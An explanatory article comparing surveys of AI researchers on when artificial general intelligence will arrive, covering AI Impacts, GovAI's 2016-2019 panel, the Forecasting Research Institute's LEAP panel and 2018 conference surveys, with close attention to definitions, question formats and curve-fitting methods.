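# Surveys of AI researchers on AGI by universities, institutes and professional bodies

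## What the surveys ask, and how an answer becomes a date

Surveys of AI researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ask when machines will match people across most or all cognitive work, and whether today's methods will get them there. Researchers have been polled this way since at least 1972. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 known polls that asked for a date. The pooled answer was after 2030 in every one, mostly between 2035 and 2050. Polls from 2016 onward gave later dates, mostly between 2040 and 2070.

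AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, has the longest-running series, with surveys of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Universities, institutes and professional bodies have run their own. In 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, compared experts with the public. In 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, surveyed researchers who had published conference papers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, published a survey in 2025.

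Most of these surveys ask when AGI will arrive. The AAAI survey instead asks whether scaling, meaning more computing power, more data and larger models built on existing methods, is likely to produce AGI. The answer doesn't imply a date, since a researcher can say no and still expect AGI within fifteen years through an idea that nobody has had yet.

Few surveys ask the same people both when AGI will come and whether current methods are enough to reach it. The news outlet Cybernews asked both in a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Its second question was whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough or whether current methods are, or might be, enough.

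Questions about the route to AGI yield percentages that readers can take more or less at face value. Asking for a date takes more work, because "human-level AI" needs a precise definition and analysts must convert the three numbers each researcher gives into one year.

### Four events under similar names

AI Impacts asks about *high-level* machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives the full wording. The definition excludes work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. In its 2019 survey, GovAI asked most respondents about *human-level* machine intelligence. Both terms are abbreviated to HLMI, but they describe quite different events.

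| Event | How much of human work | How well | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | GovAI, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| "Most human professions" | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | Walsh, 2017 |
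| AGI, undefined | Up to the respondent | Up to the respondent | AAAI, 2025 |

The AI Impacts definition is the hardest to meet. Machines that beat paid workers at 95% of economically relevant tasks but cannot rewire an old house would meet the GovAI definition but not the AI Impacts one. The same is true of machines that can do every task but cost ten times a human wage, because the GovAI definition does not include cost.

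Below the highest bar, the order is less clear. A machine that matched a typical worker in six professions out of ten would clear the "most professions" bar, and might do so before any machine cleared the 90% bar. But a machine could in principle do 90% of the tasks in every profession without being able to carry out any profession from end to end, in which case it would clear the 90% bar first. When a survey leaves AGI undefined, one respondent may picture a good office assistant and another a machine that out-thinks every scientist, yet the results combine their answers.

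AI Impacts' surveys in effect test how much wording alone can change a forecast. They ask one group of respondents when machines will be able to do every *task*, which they call "high-level machine intelligence", and another group when machines will be able to do every *occupation*, which they call "full automation of labor". The two questions look nearly the same. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out that high-level machine intelligence cannot logically come first, because occupations are presumably a subset of tasks. Yet in 2023 the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but of doing every occupation only by 2116.

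Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question also comes last in a sequence: respondents first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and only then date the automation of all occupations. People who have just thought about specific jobs may well answer differently from people who have thought about "tasks" in the abstract. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found seven articles that cited either result (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024). Six gave only the task date, which is the earlier of the two.

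### Feasible, or achieved

The definitions also differ on what it means for the event to happen. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. For the narrower milestones in its survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, it defines a task as feasible once a lab with top-tier resources could get a machine to do it in under twelve months, whether or not any lab wants to.

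GovAI's milestones had to be *achieved* and made public. Zhang and colleagues chose this wording so that anyone could later check whether a forecast had come true, which is hard to do for something a lab merely could have built. A milestone can't be achieved before it is feasible, so the change in wording should push dates later. If the 2019 respondents gave an earlier date than the 2016 respondents did, researchers have become more optimistic, but a later date may only reflect the delay between feasibility and achievement.

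GovAI asked when human-level machine intelligence would exist, while AI Impacts asked when it would be feasible. Existence is a somewhat stricter requirement, which pushes the date later, but GovAI's definition is looser in every other respect, which pushes it earlier.

### Two ways of asking for a year

Nearly all the date questions come in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the survey supplies the chances and the respondent supplies the years: how long until you would give this event a 10% chance, a 50% chance, a 90% chance? In the fixed-years format it is the other way round: what is the chance that this happens within 10 years, 20 years, 50 years? (For high-level machine intelligence the last figure is 40. It began as a typing error in the 2016 questionnaire, and AI Impacts was still using it in 2023.)

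Respondents' answers depend on the question format, although someone with settled beliefs would describe the same beliefs in either one. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of the same event within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

Adamczewski's table of the unprocessed 2023 answers shows the same thing more clearly. When the probabilities were fixed, the median respondent gave 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities. When the years were fixed, the median answers were 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A 50% chance therefore came at 20 years in one format and 40 in the other. Grace and colleagues' pooled estimates were 17 and 34 years, and the 2019 GovAI survey found a proportionally similar gap.

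Nobody has established why the two formats produce different dates. Zhang and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with the more useful one of which format produces better forecasts. Both teams randomly assign about half of the respondents to each format and combine the results, which is sensible but makes the published year depend on the mixture. AI Impacts' 2023 headline year would have been about 2040 with fixed probabilities only and about 2057 with fixed years only. Older surveys generally used fixed probabilities, so their dates lean early compared with those from mixed surveys.

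### From three answers to a curve

Whichever format a respondent gets, the result is three points, each pairing a year with a probability. To combine people who answered about different years, the analysts need to know what each person would have said about every year, so they draw a smooth curve through or near that person's three points. The curve is a cumulative distribution function, F(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened within t years. It starts at zero and never falls.

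AI Impacts and GovAI both fit a gamma curve to each respondent's answers. The curve has two parameters, a shape and a scale, with the scale measured in years. A computer searches for the pair that minimises the sum of squared differences between the probabilities the respondent gave and those on the curve.

Take shape 2 and scale 15. The formula is then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/15)(1 + t/15).

One simple way to read it is to suppose that the event needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and that each could come at any moment and takes 15 years on average. The chance that neither has come after t years is e^(−t/15), and the chance that only the first has come is (t/15)e^(−t/15). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that both have come.

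The curve reaches 10% at about 8 years, 50% at about 25 and 90% at about 58. A researcher who answered "8, 25, 58" at the end of 2023 would have almost exactly this curve, and a median year (the year by which a person or group gives the event a 50% chance) of 2048. The curve also gives a chance of about 14% within 10 years, 38% within 20 and 75% within 40, which are the figures this researcher would have given, if perfectly consistent, when asked in the fixed-years format instead.

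A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Suppose a respondent gives 5, 10 and 100 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points, meaning AGI will probably come soon, but if not, perhaps not for a very long time. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% at about 18 years and practically 100% by year 100, where the respondent said 90%. Least squares barely penalises this miss of 10 percentage points, so the fitted curve stays close to this one and loses the respondent's allowance for a very long wait.

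A fitted curve can miss the answers it is based on. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. He judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, and he fairly objects that nobody had justified the choice of the gamma family. When he refitted everyone's answers with curves flexible enough to hit all three points, the pooled result hardly changed, so the fitting step does not seem to drive the headline result.

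Another limitation is that every gamma curve, however it is fitted, eventually climbs to 100%, so a researcher who thinks machines may never do all human work has no way to register that. Zhang and colleagues raise this point about their own method when they warn against reading much into the far end of their curves.

The last step is to combine several hundred individual curves into one. AI Impacts takes the mean of the curves' probabilities for each calendar year. The GovAI team took the medians of the curves' shape and scale parameters and drew the gamma curve with those two values.

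A survey's median year is the year at which the pooled curve crosses 50%. For high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts' median year is 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its median year is 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. These four dates are a baseline for comparing the other surveys, though they vary slightly with the source and the pooling method. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, and the GovAI team got 2058 by applying its own pooling method to the 2016 answers.

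Quoting a single year also hides how gradually the curve rises. On Adamczewski's figures, the pooled curve for 2023 reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110, so the often-quoted 2047 falls within a span of nearly eighty years. Individual answers vary even more. Of those asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, about 15% said 10% or less and about 15% said 95% or more. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the median year alone. For 2023, with tasks and occupations merged and the curves pooled by median, he would say that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and probably will be (80%) by 2103.

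## Asking the same people again: the GovAI panel and LEAP

Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Either researchers changed their minds or a more optimistic set of researchers happened to reply the second time, and two separate samples can't show which. Suppose half the researchers in a field say 2040, half say 2080, and nobody changes their mind. If 60% of one year's respondents say 2040, the median is 2040. If only 40% do the next year, the median is 2080, and the whole field appears to have become more pessimistic.

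A panel puts the same question to the same people twice. The difference between a person's two answers is then either a change of mind or noise, and guesses about dates decades away are very noisy. People also drop out of panels, and those who stay may not be typical. A panel leaves out everyone who entered the field after it began, which matters because AI grew so fast after 2016.

### GovAI's panel, 2016 to 2019

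In 2019 GovAI wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and 84 replied. After excluding incomplete or unusable answers, the team could match the 2016 and 2019 forecasts of 49 people. It had asked each of them about the same event as in 2016, high-level machine intelligence, with the same wording and question format they had seen then.

In the panel's pooled forecast, the median year for the event moved from 2062 to 2076, and the chance of it happening by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%.

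Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chance alone could produce a shift that large. Their randomisation test in effect shuffles the 2016 and 2019 labels and counts how often the two pooled curves are as far apart as the real ones. On both of their main measures of distance, the shuffled curves were that far apart about one time in ten. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is one in twenty, so the shift isn't significant.

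That result is weak evidence either way, because a sample of 49 can easily miss a real change. Suppose that 60% of all researchers had moved to later dates and 40% to earlier ones. The simplest test counts how many of the 49 moved later, and at least 32 would have to move the same way to rule out an even split at the 5% level. A random sample of 49 from this population would include 32 or more who moved later only about a quarter of the time, so about three surveys in four would miss the change. GovAI's tests are more elaborate and also use how far the answers moved, but the small sample limits them too.

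The result is less clear in the answers behind the pooled curve. About half of the panel had answered in the fixed-probabilities format and the other half in the fixed-years format, and the two groups' answers showed different patterns. The table gives the median answers.

| Question format, same in both years | People | 2016 | 2019 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 27 | 17, 47 and 97 years | 20, 40 and 100 years | 0.86 |
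| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 22 | 2%, 10% and 22% | 1%, 4% and 10% | 0.026 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. Forecasts barely changed among the 27 people in the top row, whose median year for a 50% chance moved slightly earlier, from about 2063 to about 2059. The 22 people in the bottom row cut the chances they gave by half or more, even though "within 40 years" ran to 2059 in the second survey and only 2056 in the first. The later date for the whole panel therefore comes mostly from these 22 people.

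Running two tests gives two chances of a false positive, and the standard correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The p-value of 0.026 just misses it. It is also hard to see why three years of AI news would change the answers of people asked for probabilities but not those of people asked for years. One group's result may be due to chance, and we can't tell which.

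Even the direction of the change depends on which average is used. Among the 27, the mean number of years to a 50% chance fell from 453 in 2016 to 125 in 2019. Means that far above the medians can only come from a few people who named dates many centuries away, and some of them evidently gave much earlier dates in 2019.

### Why the new sample stayed put

GovAI's main 2019 sample, made up of researchers it had not surveyed before, gave a median year of 2060. The same method gave 2058 for 2016. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that opinion in the field was stable. The panel's fourteen-year slide doesn't easily fit that reading, though there are a few ways to reconcile the two.

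The most important difference is that the new sample forecast a different event, human-level machine intelligence, which is easier to achieve than high-level machine intelligence and should therefore arrive sooner. If researchers had come to expect later dates between 2016 and 2019, the easier target would have hidden the shift by making their forecasts earlier. GovAI did not put both definitions to comparable groups of new respondents, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent stability comes from the change in definition. In the 2019 survey, only the panel forecast the same event as in 2016.

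Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply again. They made up 14% of the people who did and 29% of those who didn't. They had given much earlier dates in 2016, so losing them would make the panel's 2016 forecast later than the full sample's, and it was 2062 compared with 2058. This can't explain why the same 49 people gave even later dates when they were asked again.

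The new sample may also have contained more people who entered AI during its boom years and expected more from it. The 2019 data give that idea little support, since years since graduation did not reliably predict the date a researcher gave. With only 49 people, chance alone could also explain the difference, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They call for larger panels followed over more than three years.

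### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and studies who forecasts well, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question its members every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The only earlier repeated sample they know of is the group first surveyed in 2016.

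By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had answered at least once: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. AI researchers in the usual sense are therefore a minority on the panel, unlike in GovAI's survey. This may not matter much, because the four groups' forecasts differed little in the first three surveys, and the differences were rarely statistically significant.

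The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, not a representative sample of everyone who works on AI. It picked highly cited computer scientists within age bands, so that older researchers didn't crowd out younger ones, and computer scientists who had written the top-rated papers at leading conferences. It found industry members on lists of people who had contributed to leading models or worked at heavily funded AI companies. It also invited economists who study technology, research staff at policy institutes, and people whom *TIME* magazine had named among the most influential in AI. Invitees could recommend others.

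The institute extended the four lists to about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) took part. The participants were skewed in at least two respects. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of those on the original list. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those on the original list.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts each respondent's weight until the sample matches the original list on age, gender, continent, education and several other traits, including the two above. In the weighted panel, 12% have ties to effective altruism and 16% come from top labs, and the headline forecasts barely change. Raking can only correct for measured differences. If the lab employees who joined are more sceptical than those who ignored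 the invitation, giving them more weight doesn't remove that bias.

Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes, so it gets much more thought than most surveys. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The institute awards the prizes using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. Under one well-known rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90% to sound confident. The incentive works for questions that resolve in a year or two, but a forecast about 2050 can't win a prize for a long time.

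Besides the experts, LEAP questions 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or did very well on a public forecasting site.

The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and eighth rounds. This matched group is more than five times the size of GovAI's, but it covers nine months rather than three years.

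### The AGI dates of spring 2026

The eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system that is on sale and meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

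This is stricter than GovAI's definition about how good the machine must be, since it has to beat someone near the top of each profession and not just the median worker. It is looser about which work counts, because a machine that can't lay bricks or change a dressing can still qualify. (A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and says nothing about cost.)

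The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year that will happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The "if it does" changes what 2050 means. It leaves out the 20% of cases in which no majority agrees this century. To put them back, multiply each conditional chance by 0.8:

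- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

So the experts see a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median year, which is what other surveys report, falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and possibly no single expert holds both views. By this estimate, the condition makes the LEAP date about seven years earlier. Someone who puts the chance before 2100 below 50% can still give a conditional date, but has no unconditional median year this century.

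LEAP's two-part question lets people say that AGI may not come, which the gamma curves of AI Impacts and GovAI do not. But it produces a headline year that readers can easily misread.

The event in the question is also a vote, which could lag behind the technology or never settle. The Forecasting Research Institute uses votes like this because there is no official record of when AGI arrives, but they led to an error in its first survey. The institute asked members to forecast what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it, would answer 23% while giving rapid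 progress no chance at all. The institute corrected its report, according to an update in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

LEAP has published only one set of AGI dates, so it can't yet show whether anyone's date has changed. In the spring, the institute did repeat its question about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank as a 7, electricity as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

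Individual forecasts moved more than those small increases suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% had lowered theirs by more than a point. These changes nearly cancelled out, so surveys of two separate samples would have shown only the slight rise in the average.

### How the forecasts have fared

LEAP also asks about the near future, so the Forecasting Research Institute can already check some of its experts' forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its report on the survey of November and December 2025, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

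Its example is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

The median forecast was too low, but the benchmark is a coarse measure. As a reader pointed out under the post, the set had just 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and the median forecast of 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best systems had solved one each, and three different problems in all. Each problem is worth almost seven points. A September 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

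Another case arose while the spring 2026 survey was still open. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can handle, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best system could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours.

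The 2050 date may also be too late, but errors in benchmark forecasts are weak evidence for that. A panelist can misjudge how fast programming scores will rise and still be right that AI will take decades to beat a top professional in every desk job, or even have put that date too early. LEAP could eventually show whether the members who do best on short-range questions also give earlier AGI dates than the rest, which would be a reason to trust the earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues plan to test for such a link.

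Until then, a superforecaster's date deserves no special weight here. In an earlier tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In any case, the three years between 2047 and 2050 are tiny compared with the spread of beliefs within each group.

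### Whether current methods are enough

LEAP comes close to asking about the route to AGI. Its second survey asked panelists to forecast what percentage of the expert panel will agree, by the end of 2030, that each item on a list is a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. The answers are forecasts of other people's opinions, and they don't show whether a panelist thinks more computing power would remove a limitation or a new idea is needed. The eighth survey asked more directly what will enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results mentions the question without reporting the answers.

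## Questioning people at conferences: ICML, IJCAI and the Human-Level AI conference in 2018

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University in Alabama, and two colleagues surveyed people they approached at random at three conferences, whereas GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute worked from lists of names. Two of the conferences were large mainstream meetings, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third was the Human-Level AI conference in Prague, which drew many people who work on AGI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020) that attendees in Prague gave much earlier dates for the most advanced systems than attendees at the other two conferences.

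The team collected 406 addresses, 286 at ICML and IJCAI and 120 in Prague. Half of these people replied, and 164 finished the survey, 119 from ICML and IJCAI and 45 from Prague. These counts give completion rates of 41.6% and 37.5%. The team's 2019 preprint gives different rates, so there is a mistake somewhere, though it probably doesn't matter much. If the counts are right, Prague attendees were about as likely to finish as everyone else, so an unusually high completion rate there can't explain their early dates.

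The 40% completion rate is not directly comparable with that of GovAI's 2019 survey, which was about 11%. For the GovAI survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 people who had published in 2018 at ICML or NeurIPS, another big machine learning conference. They received 524 responses, of which 296 were usable. GovAI's rate is based on everyone on its list, whereas the 40% is based on the 406 people who had already met a member of the team and given an address, so it leaves out anyone who declined in person.

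An author list also lets analysts check who did not reply, and GovAI made this check. Surveys that question people in conference corridors have no comparable list, but they can reach students, engineers and company executives who may never have published a paper.

### Shares of paid work

The team didn't ask anyone when AGI would arrive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* that "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level artificial intelligence" are poorly defined and don't necessarily describe what matters most for society. AI could transform the economy without ever matching human cognition in every area.

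Respondents to the survey estimated what share of "human tasks", meaning all the tasks that people currently do for pay, machines could feasibly do at various times.

The preprint gives a further reason for asking about partial automation. To predict when a machine will be able to do everything, a researcher has to imagine how AI might speed up its own development, or what a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might achieve. Someone who works on image recognition has no special insight into either. They may have a better idea of when machines could do half of all paid tasks, because that stage is closer and easier to picture.

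The team described five stages. In three of them, *narrow* systems, each built for a limited job, can together do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. In the other two, one *broadly capable* system can do 90% or 99% of the tasks by itself. In a hospital, for instance, one program might read scans, another plan the rota and a third write letters to patients. Together they would count towards the narrow stages. The broad stages would require a single system that could do all three jobs and most other human tasks.

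A broadly capable system that can do 90% of tasks also satisfies the narrow version, so a consistent person can't put the narrow date later than the broad one. The narrow version resembles Eric Drexler's idea that a large collection of specialised AI services could do everything people expect of AGI without any single system being an AGI. GovAI's human-level machine intelligence is similar, because machines reach it "collectively".

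Counting tasks makes "AGI" less vague, but tasks don't come in standard sizes. Driving a lorry might be counted as one task or twenty. One respondent may weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, another by wages, and another may just go through a mental list of jobs.

### What the attendees expected

The median respondent in 2018 thought that machines could already do 21.5% of human tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. For each of the five stages, respondents also estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. This fixed-probabilities format tends to produce earlier dates than the mixture of formats that AI Impacts and GovAI use.

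| Share of human tasks | Kind of system | Median wait for a 50% chance | Counted from summer 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many narrow systems | 10 years | 2028 |
| 90% | Many narrow systems | 25 years | 2043 |
| 90% | One broadly capable system | 32.5 years | About 2051 |
| 99% | Either kind | 50 years | 2068 |

Fifteen people answered "never". A median copes with that easily, since "never" is simply later than any date.

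The shares and the dates fit together fairly well at first. The rise from 21.5% to 40% to 60% is about four percentage points a year, and at that rate machines would reach 50% after seven or eight years, a little before the ten years in the table. They would reach 90% after about 17 years and 99% after about 20. But the median respondent expected those two stages to take 25 and 50 years, so progress would have to slow sharply near the end, with the last nine points taking as long as everything before them. Definitions that sound alike, such as "90% of tasks" and "every task", can therefore produce dates decades apart.

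The journal paper emphasizes the earlier forecasts more. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of machines doing 90% of tasks within ten years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that people who study the future of work should take such extreme outcomes seriously. The abstract also gives a 10% chance of machines doing 99% of tasks within 15 years. The preprint gave 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broad one.

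The preprint's higher figures look more likely to be right. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated January 2024) gives 2046 as the year by which this survey puts a 10% chance on a broad system doing 99% of tasks. That is 28 years after 2018, close to the preprint's 30, and comes from the team's pooled curve, built from gamma fits. The journal team may have broken down the data differently. Still, a 10% chance of near-total automation by 2033 is much more alarming than a 10% chance by the mid-2040s.

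The same AI Impacts list gives 2074 as the survey's year for a 50% chance, which also comes from the pooled curve. The median individual answer for the same stage was 50 years, or 2068. The abstract gives 25 years, or 2043, but for a different event. GovAI wrote to authors from the same ICML a year later and got 2060 for something close to the event in the abstract.

### The five-year estimate

The five-year period for the 40% estimate ended in the summer of 2023, but there is no good way to check the estimate. Doing so would require a list of all paid tasks, which the survey did not include, along with a way to weight the tasks and a judgement on whether a machine could feasibly do each one.

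The starting figure is no more reliable. Answers about the present covered the whole scale, as did those about five and ten years ahead. Some attendees apparently thought that machines could already do almost none of the work people do for pay, and others almost all of it. Since they were judging the same technology, they must have been counting different things. The team concluded that the answers varied too widely to have more than very little value as numerical forecasts. It did see some meaning in how they were distributed, since most answers for the present and for five years ahead were near the low end of the scale, while most for ten years ahead were near the high end.

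AI Impacts' list includes no repeat of the survey. If attendees at the same conferences in 2023 had given a median of 40% for the present, that would at least have shown that researchers' impression of progress matched their earlier forecast.

Only a loose comparison is possible. Between 2018 and 2023 language models learned to draft letters, translate and write usable code, which makes a large rise plausible for office work. Cooking, nursing and building changed far less. Whether the total rose by 18.5 points depends mostly on how much weight the physical jobs get. The ten-year estimate of 60% and the median date for narrow systems doing half of all tasks both fall in the summer of 2028, and both will be hard to check for the same reason.

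### Questions about computing power

The team also asked two questions about computing power. Earlier in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had shown that the computing power used for the most notable AI systems was growing exponentially. Attendees forecast how long that trend would last, and their pooled answers gave it a more than 75% chance of continuing for ten years.

They are unlikely to have thought through what this meant. Amodei and Hernandez had found a doubling time of about three and a half months. Ten years at that pace is 34 doublings, an increase of more than ten billion times. If the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that cost a million dollars in 2018 would cost ten quadrillion in 2028, roughly a hundred times the annual output of the world economy. Cheaper chips would close only a small part of that gap. The respondents probably meant only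 that computing power would keep growing fast.

The other question was how much faster AI research would move if every researcher had unlimited computing power. Just over half (51.2%) said the pace would at least double. The team read this as agreement that computing power matters, and it does show that. But nearly half of the respondents didn't expect even unlimited computing power to double the pace, and people who believed it was practically the only thing missing would surely have expected a bigger jump. The answers suggest that many attendees saw other bottlenecks, such as ideas, data or skilled people, though they weren't asked what those were.

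### How Prague differed

To find out who gave early dates, the team ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much answers differ with each trait of the respondents when the other traits stay the same. It used ten traits: five professional roles (student, academic, researcher, engineer and executive), three regions of residence (Europe, North America and Asia), attendance at the Prague conference, and being a woman.

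There were two outcomes for each of the five stages. One was the logarithm of the person's median, meaning the number of years until they saw a 50% chance. The other was the logarithm of their spread, the number of years between their 10% and 90% dates. Waits range from a few years to centuries, and taking logarithms stops a handful of enormous answers from dominating the result. It also lets analysts read the effects as proportions. A coefficient of −0.687 for Prague means that attendees there gave waits e^−0.687 = 0.50 times as long as otherwise similar people at the other conferences. (This takes the logarithms to be natural ones, which fits the Prague medians. With base-10 logarithms the Prague waits would be a fifth as long.)

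The table converts the team's Prague coefficients in this way. The p-values belong to the median waits.

| Stage | Median wait in Prague | p-value | Spread in Prague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 31% shorter | 0.061 | 41% narrower |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 49% shorter | 0.002 | 57% narrower |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 50% shorter | below 0.001 | 51% narrower |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 46% shorter | 0.002 | 46% narrower |
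| 99% of tasks, broad | 54% shorter | below 0.001 | 53% narrower |

Prague attendees forecast roughly half the wait that other respondents did for every stage except the easiest, where the effect is smaller and misses the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. With ten Prague coefficients, a stricter cut-off is sensible, and the four median effects for 90% and 99% of tasks would pass one of 0.005. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Prague attendees gave a median forecast of 15 years until a 50% chance of machines doing 90% of human tasks. Counted from 2018, that is 2033, ten years earlier than the date for the whole sample. Prague attendees made up more than a quarter of that sample, so a different mix of conferences would have changed the overall date.

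The journal paper also describes the Prague forecasts as more precise, but most of that precision comes from the earlier dates. If someone answers 10, 30 and 90 years for the three probabilities, their spread is 80 years. Halving every answer, to 5, 15 and 45, reduces the spread to 40 without making the person meaningfully more certain. In the last three rows of the table, the spread shrinks by almost exactly the same proportion as the median. It shrinks noticeably more only in the first two rows, which hints at some extra confidence about narrow systems.

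The results for the other traits are less informative. Researchers predicted waits about twice as long for the easiest stage as people outside the five listed roles did (p = 0.07). People living in Asia gave spreads about two and a half times as wide as other people's for both of the 90% stages, but their median dates were not reliably earlier or later. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, by contrast, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave much earlier dates. The 2018 survey was smaller and classified people by where they lived rather than where they had studied. Only seven women took part, too few to support any conclusion about gender.

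Even the conference effect explains little of the disagreement. All ten traits together explain between 6% and 16% of the variation in each outcome, so two European academics at the same conference could easily have given answers decades apart.

### Testing the forecasters

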